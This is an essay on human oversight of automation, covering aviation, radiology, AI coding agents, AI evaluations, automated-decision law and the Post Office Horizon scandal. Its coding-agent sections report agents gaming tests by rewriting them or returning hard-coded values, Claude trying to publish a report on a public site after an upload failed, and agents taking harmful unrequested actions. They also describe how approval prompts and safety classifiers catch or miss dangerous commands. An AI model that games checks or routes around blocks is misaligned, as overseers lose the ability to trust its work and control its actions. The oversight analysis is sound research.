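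The agency is cautious even though most flights would arrive safely with one pilot. A second pilot matters most in rare emergencies, and so few airliners crash that flight experience is a slow way to prove a replacement safe. If two-pilot aircraft had one fatal accident in five million flights, it would take about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show that a new arrangement was at least as safe. Regulators therefore have to rely on simulators and on reasoning about what could go wrong.

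### What removal changes besides accuracy

Copies of one program make the same mistakes, so a patient who asks another copy for a second opinion will probably get the first opinion again. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, describes the worry that a biased AI system could make mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised".

San Francisco had a mild example in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff at about the same time, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Dark traffic lights can confuse human drivers too, but those drivers don't all depend on the same office for a reply.

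Somebody has to notice such faults when they are less visible than a blocked road. An employer that no longer has supervisors check every case can still pay people to re-examine a random sample. Suppose a program handles a million X-rays and a shared fault makes 100 of its results wrong. If auditors re-read 1 per cent of the X-rays and recognise half of the faulty results they see, they have about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one. Re-reading 5 per cent raises the chance to about 92 per cent. Auditors who find one bad result must still realise that it belongs to a pattern, but they can take longer over each case than a supervisor who has to approve every one.

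These auditors need the skills of the people the machine replaced. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that the operators of automated plants were former manual operators, and worried that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. The same problem arises wherever a machine takes over the work beginners used to learn from, including when it writes code that no programmer reads. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was unthinkable. Both cost money every year, and the employer sees a return only if the machine fails so badly that people have to take over.

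The public may also object to a system that outperforms people. Bainbridge expected that people would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. The use of driverless taxis suggests that many will, at least when they can see the risk and choose whether to take it. A passenger knows that the driver's seat is empty and can call another taxi. A pedestrian in front of the car has not chosen the risk, and a patient may not know that no radiologist examined their X-ray, so they may have no chance to refuse.

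## What happens when software teams and AI companies stop reading the work?

Programmers have handed over their work to automation faster than radiologists or pilots have, partly because they can run a program to see what it does and can usually undo a mistake. Some teams now release software that no person has read.

### From suggested lines to finished work

The first AI coding assistants worked like predictive text on a phone. They suggested the rest of a line, and the programmer read the suggestion and either accepted it or typed something else.

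Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can also edit files and run commands on a computer. In a cautious setting, the agent asks permission before each step, which is level 5 of Sheridan's scale. With more freedom, it takes a task, works on it alone and returns a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a team can merge into its shared code. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* describes an early version of Codex that worked alone for up to 30 minutes. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes runs of more than six hours at OpenAI, often while the engineers were asleep.

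People still make many of the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model identified the decisions in these sessions and who had made them. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work.

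### More output than people can read

In those sessions, each prompt led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need ten minutes to get through that, and a typical session has about four such rounds. The users best able to check the work also had the most to read. Those whom the model rated as experts got about 3,200 words per prompt, compared with 600 for novices.

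Lopopolo's team built a product with about a million lines of code in five months without writing any of it by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed agents that produced about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. At about 670 lines per pull request, each engineer would have to read about 2,300 lines a day to check everything, which would take nearly eight hours at 300 lines an hour. The actual reading time would be longer, because the million lines exclude code that agents wrote and later replaced. Lopopolo writes that people's capacity to check quality became the bottleneck.

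Smaller increases also put pressure on reviewers. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company's engineers merged 67 per cent more pull requests per person per day after they adopted Claude Code. If each pull request takes as long to review as before, an engineer who used to spend six hours a week on reviews now needs ten.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

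Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. Attentive users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove inattention. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, and a user can reject it without finding a mistake.

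Many users have also stopped permission requests from appearing. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approved certain commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

An experiment gives better evidence about attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early, compared with about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

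The testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own projects may do better. The low stakes do not explain the decline during a session, although people who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent, and the testers refused only six that it allowed. If each session had 50 requests and each took five seconds to read, the testers would have spent about 73 hours reading to catch those six, or about 12 hours per command. In ordinary work, where few sessions contain a dangerous command, each extra catch would take far longer. The reading could still be worthwhile if it stopped a command that would have destroyed a company's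 data.

The experiment counted only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so a full comparison would also need to count the harmless commands blocked. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10 per cent of its sessions included a refusal, which suggests auto mode does not stop work constantly, but some of those refusals may have been false alarms.

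Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs. Still, the evidence against step-by-step approval is strong, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even though the danger was obvious.

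In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, when a classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do.

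### Disengaged, or watching for trouble?

Users were giving agents more freedom before auto mode became the default. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code take every action without their approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this share rose with experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

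That is a plausible reading, but the two groups had different ways of intervening. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one when the request appears, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas users who have turned the requests off can only interrupt. If a user refuses 3 per cent of requests and each turn contains three, about 9 per cent of turns will include a refusal. Experienced users may therefore intervene no more often in total than new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also describes the increase in intervention as small. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before they became experienced, which would make trust appear to grow with practice.

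Watching for trouble can be a better use of attention than approving every command. A user who sees an agent try the same failed repair four times can stop it and suggest another approach. But the user has to be present, and the trouble has to be visible. In the coding experiment with silent defects, participants missed most of the defects even though they were supposed to inspect the code, and someone who glances at a running agent has less chance of catching them. We also can't tell from the number of interruptions whether they came at the right moments. Experienced users may well follow the direction of the work while paying little attention to its details.

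### Supervising with a skill that may fade

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20 per cent of their work. They preferred to hand over tasks they could check easily, and one praised Claude for work "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

Several people said their trust in automation grew in stages. One compared it to using Google Maps at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute. By that stage, the user follows any detour, assuming the app has checked the alternatives. Drivers soon find out if a route doesn't reach their destination, but an engineer may not discover for months that code mishandles an unusual case.

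Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by leaving the coding to Claude. One engineer explained that someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation irrelevant to the bug, and learns how the system works by doing so. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns much less. A security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would recognise the danger.

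Some engineers solve occasional problems by hand to stay in practice, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. Others are not worried. One accepted that their skills were fading but thought they would come back if needed. Another pointed out that programmers who moved to higher-level languages lost a deep understanding of how computers handle memory, and most manage without it. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the programs that translate those languages follow fixed rules, whereas an agent has to interpret an instruction and may interpret it differently next time. Somebody still has to judge the result.

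These accounts do not measure any loss of skill, so, as with the endoscopists, the evidence of concern is stronger than the evidence of loss. The survey was not anonymous, people with strong opinions may have been more likely to volunteer, and respondents used models that are now far behind the best.

The later study of 400,000 sessions suggests that knowledge of the problem may matter more than knowledge of code. An accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a reconciliation must follow counts as an expert at that task. After adjusting for the kind of work and other differences, the study found that novices achieved what Anthropic calls verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent.

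However, a session counts as a verified success when a model judges it successful and finds evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit approval. A program with a silent defect can meet all these conditions. The figures therefore show who can get an agent to finish a job, but they don't measure whether those people would notice a mistake in the result.

### Software that nobody reads

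At StrongDM, whose software manages employees' access to other systems, three people formed a team in July 2025 to see how far they could get without writing code. Two of the team's rules forbid people to write code or review it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). This way of working has been nicknamed the "dark factory", after factories that leave the lights off because robots do not need to see (Stanford Law School, 2026, *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*).

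The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts. A program that always returns "true" passes any test that expects "true", and an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, each describing a task a user might attempt from start to finish, and often stored them where the coding agents could not see them. Language models judged the results, and the team measured "satisfaction", the share of attempts that would probably satisfy a user.

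Agents also built working imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, so that the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes a demonstration he saw in October 2025, in which simulated employees asked for access to simulated systems. He compares the hidden scenarios to tests by an outside team, which are expensive but effective at finding faults.

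StrongDM's approach is expensive too. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room for improvement. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month and says the methods would interest him far less at that price. In the checking inequality, StrongDM has replaced much of the human attention in k with spending on computing.

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI let people review pull requests but did not require it. The agent reviewed its own changes, had other agents review them, and revised the code until all the agents approved it. Automatic rules controlled the program's structure. The engineers still decided what to build and whether the product worked. They used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code, until they wrote down their principles and set agents to look for violations. People could review most of the resulting repairs in under a minute.

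Lopopolo defends this approach by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That was reasonable for a test product with hundreds of users inside OpenAI, who could report a bug and wait for a repair. It would be a poor argument for software that transfers money, because the recipient may have spent the money before anybody notices the mistake.

OpenAI has also described a more traditional approach. Two months earlier, *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) emphasised keeping people "fully accountable for every line that ships", though people can be accountable for code they haven't read.

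### What the substitutes miss

Suppose StrongDM's software passes 10,000 different scenarios without a failure. By the rule of three, it probably fails in fewer than 0.03 per cent of similar situations. But an attacker will look for a situation that nobody thought to include, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that access-control software is secure. The score also depends on a language model's estimate of what would satisfy a user, and a user who doesn't notice that the program has given a colleague too much access can still be satisfied with it.

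StrongDM's software can also pass every scenario and still fail in use if an imitation service behaves differently from the real one. As Willison understood it, agents built the imitations largely from the real services' public documentation. The team tested each imitation by checking that widely used programs written for the real service also worked with it, but this could miss differences in cases those programs do not cover. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty had a similar flaw, because they used the same GPS positions as the autopilot.

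Reviews by other models help most when the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose agents introduce 100 defects and a reviewing model finds 80. A second reviewer with the same ability and independent errors would find 16 of the remaining 20, leaving four. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same defects, all 20 remain. The team sees two approvals in both cases. Real models probably fall between these extremes.

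A machine-checked proof, the strongest automatic check, cannot establish that the team asked for the right thing. Tests run today also cannot show whether engineers will be able to understand and repair the program in five years. Lopopolo says his team does not yet know how well the structure of a program written entirely by agents holds up over time. A commentary on his account, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues that automated rules and checks can capture only part of an experienced developer's judgement, and that these tools should direct people's attention to where it matters most.

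Human reviewers miss many defects too, so these methods do not have to be perfect to be better than reading. But comparing them with reading would require counts of the defects each method misses, which neither StrongDM nor OpenAI reports.

### Should people keep approving?

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that repeated human approval is bound to deteriorate. He bases this on the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). For example, new staff in an emergency department respond to every alarm, but stop after many false ones. Brandwine expects people who approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Anthropic's testers got worse in much the same way, although they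 were poor at it from the beginning.

Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record whom it was acting for. Agents have narrow permissions and work within several layers of automatic safeguards. If Brandwine's agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, he remains responsible. Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that its customers could run many more of them if nobody had to approve each action.

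Making people responsible for their agents gives them a reason to choose tasks and permissions carefully before the work begins, while they still have real authority over it. It does not help them spot an error once the agent is running. In the checking inequality, it raises L for the owner but leaves d unchanged. An owner who cannot judge what the agent is doing is in the double bind that Woods described. The owner can use the logs afterwards to find out what went wrong, which is useful if the damage is reversible.

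Brandwine's argument applies to long series of similar approvals. Someone who examines one finished piece of work has fewer decisions to make and more context for each. Adobe and the self-driving vehicle company Nuro use auto mode, but their engineers still receive finished pull requests to review. Anthropic still advises users to personally review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

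*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses an incident in which a human reviewer stopped the most serious action. This is evidence that human review can work, but it doesn't show how often it does. Reviewing code also keeps people familiar with it, and they will need that familiarity if the agents cannot repair the code.

It therefore makes sense to automate the approval of routine steps and save people's attention for plans, finished work and irreversible actions. But a person or program still has to recognise which actions are irreversible. A team that merges dozens of pull requests a day could also end up approving finished work with as little thought as its members once gave to approving commands.

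### When evaluators run out of tasks

A company deciding how much freedom to give an agent needs to know what the agent can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

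By definition, a model with a 27-hour horizon fails at about half of the tasks of that length, so users cannot hand over such a task and rely on the result. If the failures are silent, users have to find out for themselves whether each task succeeded.

Longer tasks also make measurement more expensive. An evaluator who times three skilled people on one 27-hour task has to pay for 81 hours of work. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 432 hours in a little over 14 months, and each person would need almost 11 working weeks per task. The evaluator can estimate the time instead, but then the result depends on the quality of the estimate.

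As models solve most of the existing tasks, the results also depend more on how researchers analyse the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and those of older models by less. At the current rate of progress, newer models would make up a 20 per cent loss in little more than a month, so the correction hardly changes the overall trend. It matters more for judging what a particular new model can do.

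Some work has no answer that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but skilled people have to read and judge the work to measure this improvement. Evaluators therefore face the same shortage of human attention as the software teams.

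Limited access to evidence also makes checking harder. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Newsroom America describes its conclusion as a possible doubling of the pace. The report discloses that outside readers cannot see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

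## What do laws require of the human who decides, and who is blamed for errors?

Software teams can largely choose how closely to read an agent's work. Banks, employers and public bodies have less freedom when they use automation to make decisions about other people, because some laws give those people the right to have a human take a real part in the decision. Lawmakers then have to define what counts as a real part. A signature shows who had formal authority, but an official who signs whatever the machine recommends in effect lets the machine decide.

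### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as when a lender refuses credit. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or a contract that makes the automated decision necessary. Under those two exceptions, the person can still demand "human intervention" and contest the result.

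Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot escape Article 22's ban on "solely" automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", for example by paying someone just to click "approve". The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

A German case raised a harder problem because one company calculated the score and another issued the decision. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied an unfavourable score. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

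In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to agree, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that if only the bank's action counted as a decision, customers would have to ask the bank for an explanation it did not have, while the credit agency, which could explain the score, would have no duty to do so.

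The test in the judgment is therefore what determined the result, even if a person signed the decision. The judgment does not define "strongly". A bank that refuses every applicant below a certain score is clearly covered, but a bank whose staff weigh the score against income and savings may not be.

In 2025 the same court ruled that an Austrian woman who was refused a contract by a mobile phone company after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It added that a complex formula would not be enough. Such an explanation can reveal that the agency used a wrong address or somebody else's debt, but not whether a score based on correct data is a good forecast.

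According to AK Europa, the European Commission has proposed relaxing Article 22 by moving away from the general ban. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a compromise draft among the member states had dropped the proposal.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 regulates decisions, and the EU's AI Act also regulates the systems people use to make them. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

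The article places duties on the developer, who can do more than the operator to make errors visible. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But awareness of automation bias alone is a weak protection, as the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggested. A developer can add a warning to a manual without giving operators any new way to tell a wrong score from a right one.

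For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if both people compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested match.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act shortly before that date. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, gives the date for AI built into regulated products as 2 August 2028.

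### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone further in specifying who must prove that a person made the decision. The General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. A tool does so if its output is a non-trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

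An employer could easily claim that its recruiters barely looked at the score, and a rejected applicant could hardly prove otherwise. The state's attorney general therefore adopted rules in November 2026 that put the burden of proof on the employer. Under the rules, a score, rank or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process" (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

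The rules include the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. Relevant evidence includes an independent review of substantial other information, and the authority, expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to carry it out.

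That last requirement can eliminate the time savings that lead many employers to buy these tools. In an example from the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an employer uses a tool to pick ten interviewees from 87 applicants. If a proper review takes ten minutes per applicant, reviewing all 87 takes 14.5 hours. An employer that bought the tool to save those hours must either spend them anyway to rebut the presumption or accept that the law applies.

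Accepting the presumption means accepting that the law covers the tool, not that the decision was wrong or discriminatory. A covered employer must tell rejected applicants what part the tool played, let them correct factual errors in their data, and, as far as is commercially reasonable, offer "meaningful human review" to those who ask for it. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have the authority to override the decision, and be someone who "does not default to the system output". Staney reports that AI may not assist in this review, which the employer must finish within 45 days.

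California's new rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, have a narrower scope. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two states. With the GDPR added, the tests look like this:

| Law | When it applies | Human involvement that can take a decision outside it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing and has serious effects | A competent person with authority to change the result considers all the relevant data |
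| California | The tool substantially replaces human decision-making | A person who can interpret the output analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision |
| Colorado | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | A person with time, authority and expertise independently reviews substantial other information, and the employer can prove it |

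All three tests examine the conditions under which a person decided, because the machine's influence is hard to observe. Agreement with the machine is poor evidence of influence, since a competent recruiter who never saw its output would often agree with it. Disagreement is better evidence of independence, and the adopted rules count a decision "not consistent with" the output in the employer's favour. But that could encourage employers to collect overrides as evidence, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment made their results worse by overriding the better system.

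The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) suggested that a judgement the decision maker recorded before seeing the output would be more useful evidence. An employer could also hide the score in a random sample of cases. If recruiters reject 70 per cent of low-scoring applicants when they see the score and 45 per cent when they do not, the score accounts for about 25 rejections for every 100 low-scoring applicants. This would measure the score's influence directly, as the coin flips did in the Anthropic trial.

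The right to correct data covers only facts. In an example from the August draft, a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit because a tool has given the tenant a risk score of 82 out of 100 for damaging property. The tenant can correct a mistake in the rental history but not the score itself, because the statute excludes "opinions, predictions, scores" from correction. The August draft also treated a company as breaking the law if it could not explain how the tool had influenced the decision, which would make an opaque tool risky to use.

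Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption should be narrowed to match the statute and that companies needed at least twelve months to comply. He also objected that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. According to Staney, the adopted rules are not yet final, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

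### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks most rules requiring human oversight start from a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

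These laws all assume that people can oversee an algorithm if assigned to do so. Green reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that they mostly cannot, because they fail to recognise wrong recommendations and often override right ones. He also argued that requiring oversight that does not work makes a flawed algorithm look safe. An agency can then adopt a system it would otherwise have had trouble defending, and when the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

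Green proposes moving the burden from the official to the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm in a decision, it would have to justify doing so and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Like Green's proposal, Colorado's rules place a burden of proof on the organisation. But an employer in Colorado must prove that its manager had time, authority and other information, not that managers in that position catch errors. The employer also provides this proof after the decision, whereas Green would require proof before the system is in use.

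Correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person in an automated decision. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). A person can take over when a system breaks down, explain and justify a decision, treat the affected person with dignity, or slow the process down. Somebody who loses a disability benefit may reasonably want an official to hear the case even if the official is no more accurate than the program. But Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what role that person should play, and then fail to provide what the role requires.

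Johann Laux accepts much of Green's evidence but draws a different conclusion in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He distinguishes people who help make a decision from people who correct it afterwards, and argues that institutions should plan for either to be incompetent or badly motivated. Democracies do this with officials through limited terms, collective decisions and review by courts. With such safeguards, oversight can be worth having even though individual overseers are unreliable.

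Green's proposal is also hard to apply to decisions with no ground truth, such as whether to detain a defendant, because an agency may be unable to prove that judges catch a risk score's errors. Under a strict burden of proof, a court then could not use the score. But nobody can show how often judges wrongly detain defendants without a score either, so the rule would exempt the older practice from a test it could not pass. A defender of Green could answer that a bad score affects every courtroom that buys it, while a judge's bad habits affect only one.

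In the experiments, people improved an AI system's results on bird pictures but made them worse on hotel reviews. These findings support his demand for evidence about each task, but not the strongest version of his claim, that people cannot oversee algorithms at all.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

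One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Misled about how much water was in the reactor, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Early accounts emphasised operator error, but the display did not measure what the operators needed to know.

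Elish describes who tends to get blamed, but her cases cannot show how often the blame is unfair. An operator who was the last to touch the controls may also have been careless. One way to judge is to ask whether the operator had a check that would have worked. The officers of the Royal Majesty could have checked the second receiver, so they deserve some of the blame along with the equipment's designers. An official who approves a risk score that they cannot check is in the double bind Woods described, and any blame for an error in the score belongs mostly to those who chose the arrangement.

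An oversight law that only requires a named person to approve each decision can make the problem worse, because that person can then be blamed for errors. It can help to require the organisation to prove that the person had time, evidence and authority, since this makes it harder to blame someone who had none of them.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Subpostmasters, who ran local post offices in the United Kingdom, had no working check on their accounting system, and no law required one. The Post Office installed the system, called Horizon and supplied by Fujitsu, from 1999. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference.

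Some of the shortfalls were not real. Software faults could make them appear in the accounts, and Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. A subpostmaster could recount the cash but could not look inside the system to find out why its figure was higher. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions.

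Subpostmasters also had to confirm their accounts to keep trading, so their formal authority over the accounts made them easier to hold liable for shortfalls. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, repeatedly called for help with unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. In 2007 the judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove that they were wrong. He could not, and he went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay legal costs of about £321,000.

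In criminal cases, a legal presumption added to the difficulty. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it was impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. A defendant had to find such evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs and the technical knowledge, and the Post Office was often also the prosecutor.

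The presumption is useful because, without it, a trial involving a phone bill or a shop receipt might need an expert on the computer that produced it. But a system can be reliable in general and still be wrong in many of the cases that reach a court. Suppose 14,000 branches balance their accounts every week and the software creates a false shortfall once in 10,000 accounts. That produces about 73 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 73, a shortfall is as likely to be false as real.

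In 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing most of the remaining convictions by statute.

In July 2025, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, which covers the harm to the victims and their compensation. Williams found that courts had convicted about 1,000 people based wholly or partly on Horizon data, and that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal. He also found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained "the fiction" that its data was always accurate.

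The subpostmasters closely fit Elish's description. But people at the Post Office and Fujitsu also had information about the faults and did not give it to defendants, which a better display in the branches would not have prevented.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which was still law when the consultation closed that April. A group of lawyers and computer scientists had already proposed an alternative in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall, Christie and colleagues, 2021). Anyone relying on a computer record would first have to disclose the system's known faults, security standards and records of changes. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. The burden would therefore fall on the party that can see the logs, much as Colorado places it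 on the employer that knows how its recruiters work.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act governs military targeting. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. What is feasible depends on how much time and information they have, so commanders and software can change what the rule requires by changing either one.

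The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 put these legal requirements under great pressure. Palantir's Maven, an AI system that helps identify and select targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 people, most of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

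A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer because many people can work at once. Twenty reviewers working around the clock would have had almost half an hour for each target, and five would have had about seven minutes. The number of reviewers and what they could look at therefore matter more than the rate.

The reported causes also point to different people. If the intelligence was out of date, the fault began with whoever maintained it, and a reviewer who checked the proposed target against the same old file would have found no discrepancy. If people ignored a warning, a working check existed and they failed to use it. Over-reliance on AI could mean that analysts approved targets without checking them, or that their superiors set a pace too fast for anyone to check properly.

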